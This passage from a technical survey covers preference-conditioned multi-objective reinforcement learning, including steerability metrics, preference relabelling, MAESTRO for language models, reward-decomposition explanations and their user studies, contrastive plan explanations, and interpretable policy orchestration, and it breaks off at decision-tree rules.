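The separate correlations are more informative than a single score for the whole policy. In MOBA, the weight on towers had almost no effect. In Snake, agents with more weight on eating the remains of other snakes earned less from eating them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the reward design may be the cause. The weights also sum to one, so another possible cause is that more weight on remains leaves less for avoiding collisions, and a snake that dies early has less time to eat.

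Rank correlation doesn't measure how much an outcome changes. If speed rose at every step of the slider, but only from 5.00 to 5.01 in total, the correlation would still be 1. A robot that switched from Frugal to Fast at exactly the right weight would score only about 0.87, because most of its outcomes are tied. The table also describes the best of many training runs, so it doesn't show how steerable a typical run is.

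### When coverage improves and control gets worse

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same disagreement on larger problems. Their benchmark simulates a city planner who divides resources such as water and labour among competing demands. To calculate an ordering score, they raise the weight on one objective at a time, compute the rank correlation between the weight and the result, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and average over the objectives.

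On three problems with 100 resources and 100 demands, they compared a plain network with one that represents which demands depend on which resources. In one problem, the second network raised hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million, but the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54. If 0.5 means no correlation, as it would if a correlation were rescaled in the obvious way to run from 0 to 1, that network barely responded to the weights in the intended order. The other two problems showed the same pattern less strongly.

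Jiang and colleagues also report the share of a policy's outcomes that are not dominated by any of its other outcomes. For the more elaborate network on this problem, that share was only 15%. A user whose weights led to one of the other 85% could have had a better outcome by choosing different weights.

Another example is the flow policy by Yang and colleagues, a generative network that learns from recorded runs of simulated robots and produces short sequences of movements to fit the requested weights. They score its alignment by comparing the direction of each outcome with that of a reference outcome for the same weights. A score of 1 means the directions match, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. On a hopping robot, an extra round of training on the best recorded runs raised hypervolume from 20.1 million to 20.8 million but lowered alignment from 0.92 to 0.56.

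They also tested weights from regions they had removed from the training data. Alignment was at least 0.97 for four of the six simulated robots, 0.85 for another and 0.54 for the hopping robot. A slider can therefore work between the settings a network was trained on, but the designer has to check it for each task.

### Strength of response and side effects

A user also needs to know how far an objective moves when she raises its weight and what else changes. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in a given direction while users adjusted five aspects of its style: energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. They raised each weight from 0.05 to 0.95, keeping the other four in proportion, and calculated three quantities:

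- Response: the average rise in an objective per unit of its own weight.
- Leakage: the average size of the change in the other objectives.
- Selectivity: response divided by leakage, averaging each over the five weights first.

They asked where in training to combine the objectives. The earliest option is to combine the rewards, so that a single critic predicts one number. The robot example above combines the advantages, which are calculated later. PPO limits how much one update can change the policy, and a designer can apply this limit to each objective separately before combining the losses. Finally, a method called PCGrad calculates the change to the network that would improve each objective, then removes the conflicting parts of these changes before adding them together.

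| Software and point of combination | Response | Leakage | Selectivity | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.316 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.109 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.103 |
| ProtoMotions, PCGrad | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.104 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.238 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.298 |
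| MimicKit, loss | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.290 |

Combining the rewards early gave the strongest response and the most leakage in both software systems, ProtoMotions and MimicKit. It gave the highest hypervolume in ProtoMotions but the lowest in MimicKit. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

Some sliders barely work, which the averages don't show. When advantages were combined in ProtoMotions, the response to the smoothness weight was 0.009, and a higher weight gave a smoother walk in only 53% of comparisons, close to chance. Foot height had a response of 0.575 and the right order 98% of the time. When rewards were combined, the energy weight changed energy use by 0.295 but changed the other styles by 0.441 on average, so a user who adjusted it would mostly notice changes in the other styles.

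High selectivity isn't always good, because a policy can achieve it by changing very little, and leakage isn't always a fault. When the delivery robot switches from Frugal to Fast, it gains 9 in speed and loses 9 in saved energy, so its selectivity is 1 even though the slider works perfectly. The measure doesn't distinguish unavoidable losses from side effects that better training could remove.

### How training can narrow the range of preferences

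Some of these faults may come from the way a network reuses its experience. Many algorithms store past actions with the weights used at the time and train on them repeatedly. To learn more from this stored data, some researchers adopted hindsight relabelling from work on robots that learn to reach goals. If a robot arm misses its target, the algorithm relabels the place it reached as the target, which turns a failure into a correct example.

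Relabelling for preferences replaces the requested weights with the trade-off that the agent achieved. Suppose the robot had weights of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for energy but earned 4 for speed and 1 for energy. Scaling these rewards to sum to one gives relabelled weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Bonin and colleagues point out that the analogy with goals is weak. When an arm reaches a place, its movements are an example of how to get there, but the way the robot drove to earn (4, 1) may not be the best for someone who wants weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

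They first found that the standard calculation of relabelled weights wrongly sets negative totals to zero, so an objective that counts as a cost, such as energy use, never gets any weight. A result of (4, −6) becomes (4, 0), which gives weights of 1 and 0. On four tasks with such a cost, this error made between 86% and 100% of the relabelled weights useless. Min-max normalisation of each objective fixed the error, and on one of the tasks it removed the harm from relabelling entirely.

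They used the corrected method to test four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, for a total of 36 combinations. Relabelling lowered expected utility in 19 of them, by up to four standard deviations. It made no clear difference in 16 and helped in one.

Bonin and colleagues call the cause "preference coverage collapse". A simulated hopping robot that falls over early achieves much the same trade-off whatever its weights were. Relabelling then replaces the many requested preferences with that one narrow trade-off, so the critic gets little training on the rest. They measure the damage as the share of possible weights for which the policy trained with relabelling achieves less than 90% of the utility of the one trained without it. This share averaged 69% across the 19 harmed combinations.

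The share was larger where the harm was greater, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between the share and the change in expected utility. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities come from the same test results, as they acknowledge. In a better test, they varied how much of the stored experience they relabelled. On one hopping task, relabelling half did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of it lowered expected utility by about 3.5 standard deviations. Keeping a minority of the requested weights prevented most of the damage.

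Their remedy is to train on a mix of the two sets of weights, 75% requested and 25% achieved. In the example above, the robot would train with a weight of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35 for speed and 0.65 for energy. Mixing reduced the average share of badly served weights from 69% to 6%. It restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations but worsened one that had been unaffected. The tests covered only simulated control tasks with two or three objectives.

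### Language models with stated weights

Some systems let users express preferences in words. Yang and colleagues' robots accept phrases such as "run economically" alongside numerical weights. Removing the phrases made little difference on most tasks, while removing the weights lowered hypervolume on all six tasks. Yang and colleagues generated the phrases from the weights with fixed templates, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would handle a user's own wording.

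A language model can take preference weights as text in its prompt. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, using separate reward models (networks that score a response) for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's request. They score the response on each quality, combine the scores using the same weights, and train the model on the combined score.

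Other methods need several models. A developer can train one for every set of weights, or train one for each objective and then mix their parameters or their next-word predictions. With a single model, the developer has to choose which weights to train on without knowing beforehand which will work. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked well enough for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the Pareto front collapse for humour and helpfulness, where drawing mostly lopsided weights recovered it.

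Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the choice as training proceeds:

1. Start by drawing all weights with equal probability.
2. Generate responses under a sample of weights and calculate the weighted reward of each response.
3. Shift the probabilities towards the weights that produced low rewards.
4. Train the model on weights drawn from the new distribution, then repeat from step 2.

Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO produced the best front on most of their tasks. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any of the alternatives and about a tenth as many as training a model for each set of weights.

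But a low weighted reward doesn't always mean the model needs more practice. For the delivery robot, the best possible score is 10 at a speed weight of 1 but only 5.5 at a weight of 0.5. The same rule would keep returning to balanced weights even after the robot had learned all it could there. To find the weights where training would help most, the method would need to estimate how far the model is from its best possible score, which is much harder.

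A percentage in the prompt, such as "80% harmless", is a weight on the output of a reward model. If that output were multiplied by ten, the same percentage would specify a different trade-off. Users can easily misread it as a promise that 80% of the responses will be harmless, or that the model will be four times as harmless as it is helpful.

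## Explaining an action or a plan by what it gains and loses on each objective

An owner who has set the weights on her objectives may still wonder why the robot took a particular turn. A contrastive explanation names an alternative and lists what it would have gained and lost on each objective. Researchers have built such explanations for single actions and for whole plans, and have tested both on people.

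### Splitting the value of an action

Many agents predict a value for each available action and take the action with the highest one. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy afterwards. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, consider agents whose reward is a sum of several types, such as a penalty for crashing and a bonus for landing safely. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the action value splits in the same way:

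Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each part includes only one type of reward. If the objectives have preference weights, each part is the predicted total for one objective multiplied by that objective's weight.

Suppose the delivery robot can take either the main road or a lane at a junction. It predicts totals of 8 for speed and 2 for saved energy on the main road, and 5 and 4 on the lane. With equal weights, the main road is worth 4 + 1 = 5 and the lane is worth 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, so the robot takes the main road. Subtracting the lane's weighted totals from the main road's explains the choice, because the main road is 1.5 better on speed and only 1 worse on saved energy. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart.

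Splitting the values by objective works only if the score is a sum of the objectives, so it would not suit an owner who judged a run by the lower of its two totals. The agent also has to choose actions by comparing these values. An agent trained with PPO does not, because it uses its critic only in training. A designer could still split the critic's predictions by objective, but the bars would show what training rewarded, not how the agent chose the turn.

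### Showing only the decisive reasons

Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 with more than ten types of reward, and a chart with that many bars is hard to read. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps just enough advantages to justify the choice and just enough disadvantages to show why all of those advantages are needed.

Suppose the robot has five types of reward and chooses a steep, smooth road over a flat, cobbled path that runs past some houses. The differences, with the weights already applied, are:

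| Reward type | Steep road minus cobbled path |
|---|---|
| Speed | +6 |
| Parcel protection | +3 |
| Quiet near homes | +2 |
| Saved energy | −7 |
| Brake wear | −1 |

The explanation takes four steps:

1. Add up the disadvantages: d = 7 + 1 = 8.
2. Collect advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds d. Speed alone gives 6, which is too little. Speed and parcel protection give 9. These two are the critical advantages, written MSX⁺.
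3. Subtract the smallest critical advantage from their sum: v = 9 − 3 = 6. If any one of the critical advantages were missing, the rest could add up to no more than this.
4. Collect disadvantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds v. Saved energy alone gives 7, which is enough. It is the only critical disadvantage, written MSX⁻.

The owner sees three bars instead of five. Speed and parcel protection together outweigh everything against the steep road, but neither alone would outweigh the extra energy use. If Δ is the difference on each type, MSX⁺ is the smallest set of types whose Δ values add up to more than d, and MSX⁻ is the smallest set whose −Δ values add up to more than v. When several sets are equally small, the method picks the one with the largest sum.

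How much shorter the explanation becomes depends on the numbers. If the choice depends on every advantage and disadvantage, none of the bars can be dropped. If the chosen action is better on every reward type, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty because there is no trade-off to explain.

The short version doesn't give the margin, which is 3 in the full table, and its three remaining bars suggest 2. It also selects reasons by their size under the agent's weights, which may not match the reader's interests. Someone who lives beside the cobbled path would look for the noise bar, which the method has removed.

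### The weight at which the choice flips

The split also shows how much the weights can change before the choice changes. At the junction between the main road and the lane, if w is the weight on speed, the main road scores 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w and the lane scores 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w. The scores are equal at w = 0.4. The robot prefers the main road above that weight and the lane below it.

With two objectives, this threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The main road gains 3 on speed and loses 2 on energy, so the threshold is 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. An owner with a speed weight of 0.5 could treat the difference of 0.1 as a safety margin, because the robot would turn into the lane only if she lowered the weight by more than that.

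But the calculation assumes that the robot would drive the same way after the turn whatever the weights, because the values (8, 2) and (5, 4) come from the policy it follows at equal weights. When the weights change, a preference-conditioned policy changes its later behaviour as well as the turn.

Suppose the robot can either sprint along the main road, which gives (8, 2), or coast along it, which gives (3, 6). The lane is too narrow to offer this choice and always gives (5, 4). At equal weights, sprinting scores 5 and both coasting and the lane score 4.5, so the bars for the main road show (8, 2). At a speed weight of 0.3, the robot would stay on the main road and coast, for a score of 5.1. The threshold wrongly predicts that it will take the lane, because it compares the lane's score of 4.3 only with sprinting's 3.8.

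With these numbers, the robot doesn't take the lane at any weight. It switches from sprinting to coasting at a speed weight of about 0.44, but its turn stays the same. To find the weights at which the turn actually changes, a designer has to recalculate the action values for each setting, using the later behaviour that setting would produce. The designer can do this if the network that predicts the values also takes the weights as an input.

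### Learning parts that match the behaviour

An agent learns its action values from experience, and the parts can be wrong even when the agent performs well. After each step, it moves its estimate for one type of reward towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value, for that type, of a next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ in which next action they assume:

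- The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) assumes the action that is best for that type alone.
- Decomposed SARSA assumes the action that the agent takes next in training, including the random actions it takes to explore.
- Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) assumes the action with the highest total over all types.

On the main road, HRA would predict a speed of 8, because its speed estimate assumes sprinting, and saved energy of 6, because its energy estimate assumes coasting. No way of driving achieves both. Decomposed SARSA would include losses from random wrong turns that the robot stops making after training. Only drQ is designed to estimate the totals the finished policy will earn. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that its estimates converge to the correct values for each objective under the best policy if they are stored in a table, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

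They demonstrated the problem in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the correct values exactly. An agent trained with HRA stopped directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall until time ran out. The bars showed that the agent predicted some extra gold for every action that did not collect the treasure. It estimated gold as if it would fetch the gold later, and treasure as if the treasure would still be available. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, so the agent always rated waiting higher. Neural-network versions of the other two algorithms learned nearly correct values.

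The bars also helped the researchers find faults in a simulated moon lander. To make learning easier, its designers had added extra rewards, called shaping rewards, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Near the pad, these dominated the choice of action, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. In another case, an agent predicted large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the numerical method that adjusts the network during training. A single total would probably have hidden both problems, but the people who found them were experts who knew what to look for.

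### What people learn from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four areas of a map. Participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both, or no explanation. The bars covered six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the network's output.

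At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than people who had seen no explanation (p = 0.005). Neither display alone significantly improved scores over no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, those who had seen bars, with or without maps, scored higher than the rest (p = 0.012). The evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

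Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars, but this is less impressive because the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. A more interesting result is that eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent exaggerated its predicted losses from harming friends. It predicted heavy losses even when it was attacking an enemy, although after training it harmed friends only when it had no other option. It made these predictions because it had learned with decomposed SARSA, and its random exploration had included attacks on its own side.

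The explanations were much less useful for predicting what the agent would do next. No group became more accurate as the session went on. At three of the decision points, people with both displays made the worst predictions and people with no explanation made the best. At another, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

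Reading two displays also took a lot of effort. At every decision point, showing people both added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. The people who had both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. The journal version of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), describes the combination as "far from a panacea".

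In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. They trained four driving agents and three Pacman agents with different rewards. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. For each pair of rewards, participants recruited online judged which one mattered more to the agent, or whether the agent was indifferent. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159.

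Each participant saw an agent in a few situations (eight for driving and five for Pacman), with or without reward bars. The researchers sampled these situations at random for some groups. For others, they chose them with HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises a policy by the moments when the choice of action matters most.

The bars improved people's judgements in both studies, however the researchers picked the situations (p = 0.014 and 0.018 for driving, p < 0.001 for Pacman). Picking them with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall for people who had the bars. It helped people without the bars in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not in driving.

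Septon and colleagues suggest that combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS may have helped for two agents because their priorities were close. For the driving agent that earned 8 for speed and 5 for lane changes, people who saw bars and HIGHLIGHTS were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars and random situations. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference is only suggestive. For a Pacman agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, the figures were 31% and 20%. A random guess among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so neither group had identified the preference.

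People who saw the bars made better judgments than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

A test of this kind is attractive because the researchers set the rewards and know the right answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a similar test for comparing explanation methods, in which researchers train separate agents on different goals in the same environment and ask people to identify an agent's goal from a situation and an explanation. In the Pacman study, however, the rewards alone didn't settle what each agent preferred, so Septon and colleagues also examined its action values over several games. The bars in the explanation display those same values, so the right answers were not fully independent of the explanation.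 Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that the task may have favored reward decomposition.

The bars are also hard to read because a tall bar can mean either that a reward has a high weight or only that there is a lot of it to collect. One of the Pacman agents weighted all its rewards equally, and an ordinary pill earned only 1 point while a ghost earned at least 20. The agent still concentrated on pills, because the maze is full of them. Participants in this study saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they could not compare that action with an alternative.

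Bars also leave out the events that produce the totals, so other researchers try to show what would happen after each action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present COViz in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. It displays the path that follows the agent's chosen action next to a path that follows a different one. They see it as a complement to reward decomposition and studied the two together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2025) explain an action by the trajectory the agent is likely to follow afterwards. For the robot at the junction, either approach could show whether the speed of 8 came from an open road or from rushing through a crowded crossing.

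### Explaining a whole plan

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) compares complete plans, because a single action can look wasteful and still be part of a good plan. The agent is a planner, which calculates its policy from a known model of the environment instead of learning by trial and error. The paper's example is a robot that crosses a building while trying to keep its travel time short, avoid collisions and stay out of people's way.

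To explain a plan in familiar terms, the designer first has to describe the building in those terms. Each location has a type of area (public, semi-private or private), and each movement has a distance and a density of obstacles. For each objective, a function uses these attributes to calculate the expected cost of one step in that objective's unit. Travel time, for instance, depends on distance and driving speed. The planner adds up the costs over the route to get a total for each objective, then minimises a weighted sum of the totals.

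Because the totals stay separate, the planner can report them in ordinary language. Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Counts of events, such as an expected 0.8 collisions.
- Standard measurements, such as a travel time of 10 minutes.
- Scores without a standard unit, such as intrusiveness.

For an objective like intrusiveness, the explanation gives the number of places at each level, for example five where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. The sum of the penalties would mean nothing to a user.

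The planner then looks for alternatives that improve on the chosen plan in one respect. If the delivery robot used this method while following Fast, with weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for energy, it would work as follows:

1. Pick an objective, say saved energy, which is 1 under Fast.
2. Set a target improvement, say 3 units, so that an alternative should save at least 4.
3. Reduce the weight on energy to almost nothing, keep the other weights, and find the best plan that meets the target. Steady at (5, 5) and Frugal at (1, 10) both qualify, and Steady wins because it is faster.
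4. Repeat for the other objectives. No plan is faster than Fast, so the text reports that speed is already at its best possible value.

Sukkerd and colleagues allow only deterministic plans as alternatives, since a user will carry out a route once and random mixtures are harder to describe. Combined with the target, this lets the method find Steady, which no weighted sum would select. The planner fills in a template with the result:

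> I could save 4 more units of energy by driving at a steady pace instead, but this would reduce speed by 5 units. I decided against it because the saved energy is not worth the lost speed.

The size of the target affects which alternatives the user sees. If the required improvement were 5 instead of 3, only Frugal would qualify, and the owner would not learn that Steady exists. If it were very small, the alternative might be almost identical to the current plan and teach her nothing. Sukkerd and colleagues deal with this by letting the search miss the target at a penalty, provided that the alternative does no worse than the current plan on the targeted objective. They leave the target and penalty to the designer.

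The last sentence of the template gives no reason for the verdict beyond the weights, but a reader can infer something about those weights from it. In one of Sukkerd and colleagues' examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If nothing else differs between the routes, the robot must be treating one collision as worse than 12.5 minutes of delay. A user who thinks a light bump is less bad than that delay can see where she disagrees with the robot and act on it.

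### Testing whether people can spot the wrong plan

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations by asking people to judge whether the robot's plan was the best available. Each participant received a set of prices to use as their preferences, such as $1 for each second of travel time, and then judged three plans. Half of the plans in the study were the best possible under the participant's prices, and the robot had calculated the other half with different weights.

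They recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. All participants saw the route on a map and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of the remaining 99 also saw contrastive explanations with one to three alternatives.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The paper at one point describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect, because odds are not probabilities. Converting the fitted model into probabilities for a typical participant and question gives:

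| | Plan is the best for the user | Another plan would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 68% correct | 44% correct |
| With explanation | 89% correct | 75% correct |

The explanations made people about 1.3 times as likely to answer correctly when the plan was right for the user and 1.7 times as likely when it was wrong. Without the explanations, people recognised a bad plan less than half the time, which suggests that they tended to accept whatever the robot proposed.

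The explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a 0-to-4 scale, from about 2.8 to about 3.2. Confidence was practically the same whether or not the plan suited the user. People who saw explanations of an unsuitable plan still accepted it about a quarter of the time.

The size of the benefit is partly due to the task. People without explanations had to think of a better route themselves, while the others were given up to three alternatives and could score each one with a calculator. This is a fair test of whether alternatives help, but a real owner's task is harder because she has no list of numerical values for her own preferences.

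Checking the alternatives also can't prove that a plan is the best. If one of them scores better under the user's weights, the robot's plan is not the best for her. If none does, a better plan may still exist, because the planner kept its own weights on the other objectives when it searched. When searching for a faster route, for example, it would still use the robot's weights to trade collisions against intrusiveness. A user with different weights might prefer a route that the explanation doesn't include.

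### Accurate accounts of wrong estimates

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people can come to trust a plausible but untrue explanation added after training. Reward decomposition avoids this problem when the agent picks its action by adding up the same values that the bars display. The bars are then faithful, meaning that they describe the agent's calculation correctly, but the values they show may still be wrong about the world.

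Suppose the main road is much steeper than the robot has learned, so that it earns (8, 0) instead of (8, 2). With equal weights, the main road is then worth 4, and the robot should have taken the lane, which is worth 4.5. The bars would still show a gain of 1.5 on speed and a loss of 1 on energy, because they are based on the robot's estimates, but the true loss on energy is 2. An owner who read the bars would understand exactly why the robot made the turn but could not see that it was a mistake.

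Septon and colleagues argue that the decomposed values reflect how their agents actually decide. This is true in that the agents choose actions by adding up those values. But they trained the agents with HRA, whose estimates assume a different future for each type of reward. The participants may therefore have learned which values the agents compared, but not how much reward the agents would go on to receive.

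A designer can check part of this by recording the rewards the robot receives on each objective after each turn and comparing them with the predictions. If the robot repeatedly predicts that the main road will save 2 units of energy and it saves none, the energy estimate is wrong. The lane is harder to check because a robot that always takes the main road collects no new evidence about it. Every contrastive explanation depends on the value of an action the agent rejected, so the agent has to try some inferior actions during training to make the comparison reliable.

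Finding a faulty estimate doesn't show how to repair it. Milani and colleagues suggest combining reward decomposition with methods that trace each estimate to the training experiences that influenced it. The designer could then see, for example, that the energy estimate for the main road came mostly from runs with an empty parcel tray.

Planners have a similar weakness. The values in Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations are calculated exactly from a model of the building. If the model has the wrong density of obstacles in a corridor, the plan, the alternatives and the text will all contain the same error. Participants in their study had to take the stated figures as correct, so the results don't show whether explanations help people notice a bad model.

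An explanation leaves out any concern that has no objective of its own, and better estimates would not fix this. Fast's shortcut across the school playground, for example, would appear only as extra speed. The explanation could still have every number right and correctly state that no faster route exists. Combining several concerns into one objective causes a milder version of the problem. If the robot has a single reward for safety, a bar of −2 could mean scratched paint or a risk to a child.

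Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they want to see and dividing the reward accordingly. The designer would have to do this before training, since the agent learns a separate estimate for each component. If a user thought of the playground only after watching the robot drive across it, the agent would need a new reward and at least some new training before any bar could show the playground.

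## Policies and policy sets with readable structure

Systems that are interpretable by design differ in which part a person can read. In some, it is a switch between policies, so the delivery robot's owner could see which policy is driving. In others, it is a set of rules that picks every action, so she could see why the robot turned. It may also be a known relation between a policy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its returns, so she could work out how to change the policy to get a little more speed.

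### A visible switch between policies

An owner who can't write a reward for staying off the school playground could show the robot how careful drivers behave. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, built an agent that learns one of its objectives this way:

1. Train a reward policy on the ordinary reward.
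2. Collect demonstrations of acceptable behaviour and apply inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would account for it.
3. Train a constraint policy on the inferred reward.
4. Train an "orchestrator" that decides at every step which of the two policies acts.

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that looks at some facts about the situation, picks one of a few options and learns from the payoff of the option it picked. For each policy, it keeps an estimate of how the payoff depends on the situation, together with a range of uncertainty. At each step it draws one plausible estimate for each policy at random and picks the policy with the higher predicted payoff. The uncertainty shrinks with experience, so the choice becomes less random. The payoff is:

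λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R)

Here r_C is the inferred constraint reward for the step and r_R is the ordinary reward. V_C and V_R, which account for later consequences, are the predicted values of the next state under the constraint policy and the reward policy. The user sets λ between 0 (only the ordinary reward counts) and 1 (only the constraint counts).

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the agent on the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. Two capsules make the ghosts edible for a short time, and eating a ghost earns 200 points. The researchers declared eating ghosts unacceptable, but the agent could learn this only from 100 demonstrations. These came from a trained policy rather than from people. The policy was trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and it acted at random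 3% of the time to imitate human error.

| Policy, over 100 games | Average score | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward policy | 1,676 | 2,170 |
| Constraint policy | 1,269 | 1,370 without eating ghosts |

The constraint policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use it whenever a ghost was edible and to use the reward policy otherwise. This division is sensible because the agent can't break the rule when no ghost is edible.

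As λ increased, the agent's behavior changed almost entirely in one jump. It ate many ghosts up to a λ of 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The reward sizes roughly explain this. After rescaling, the inferred penalty for eating a ghost is about 930 points, so eating one adds 200(1 − λ) − 930λ to the payoff if later effects are ignored. That amount is positive when λ is below about 0.18 and negative when it is above. The user of this agent therefore has a slider that changes behavior suddenly, as does the owner who moves between Frugal and Fast.

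The record of which policy acted is exact because the switch is part of the agent. In this experiment, a person could also read the reason for each switch, because the orchestrator's only changing input was the distance to the nearest edible ghost. Its learned preference between the policies is therefore a threshold on that distance. With dozens of inputs, the rule would be much harder to state.

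The two policies may still be unreadable, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. A viewer who sees that the constraint policy is active can't tell whether the constraint made any difference, since both policies might have moved towards the same dot. Marking the steps where they disagree would help. The experiment measured scores and ghosts eaten, so only the design supports the claim that the switch makes the agent easier to understand.

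A designer could instead combine the two rewards before training, or pool demonstrations of both kinds of behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues chose to combine finished policies because the other methods produce a single policy with no visible switch. A visible switch would let the delivery robot's owner trace each part of the total reward to a policy. Suppose the robot drives three of its five street segments with Fast and two with Frugal. Fast contributes (6, 0.6) and Frugal contributes (0.4, 4), for a total of (6.4, 4.6). Unlike the coin toss, the mixture gives this result on every run. But the sum is only right if the way the robot drives one segment doesn't affect the next. If Fast arrives at a junction too quickly for Frugal to coast, the total will be wrong even though the log of switches is correct.

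### Routing by preference

Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, also choose among a few policies, but they choose for a whole run. Their method trains a small set of basis policies, three in most of the experiments, by repeating these steps:

1. Draw preference weights and record runs by randomly chosen basis policies.
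2. Go through the situations in each run and calculate the weighted reward that each policy's own actions would have earned there.
3. Assign the run to the policy with the highest total.
4. Update each policy using only the runs assigned to it.

This keeps runs that suit one set of preferences from disturbing a policy that serves another. After training, the router gives each user the basis policy with the highest weighted return. Zhang and colleagues prove that no mixture of the basis policies can do better under a weighted sum, so the robot would never switch policies on the road if its owner's weights were fixed. If the basis consisted of Fast, Steady and Frugal, the router would also never pick Steady, because either Fast or Frugal would again score higher under any weights.

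A set of three policies is short enough to show to a person, with the vector return of each and the weights that lead to it, but it may not be a fair summary of the possible behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely mixtures of the basis policies could reproduce the situations and actions that occur under the policies for other preferences, with 0 indicating a perfect match. On a simulated hopping robot, the average mismatch was 1.33 for the three policies that their algorithm learned, compared with 0.44 for three policies selected from a pool of candidates and 0.23 for fifteen. A person who watched only the three learned policies could miss much of the behaviour that suits other preferences.

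Routing worked well as a training method. On the same robot, it reached a hypervolume of 18.3 million, compared with 15.6 million when runs were assigned at random to the same number of policies.

The "trajectory attribution" in the title is a separate method that estimates how much each training run helped or harmed a policy. Zhang and colleagues say it makes the ensemble easier to interpret. They tested whether its estimates agreed with the measured effects of the training data, and whether using them to select training tasks raised the reward. Good results on these tests show that the estimates are useful to an engineer, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the method helped anyone understand the policies or the routing better.

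### Rules that pick the action

In a decision tree, a person can follow every step from the situation to the action. A small tree for the delivery robot might be:

- If the charge is below 30%, take the flat road.
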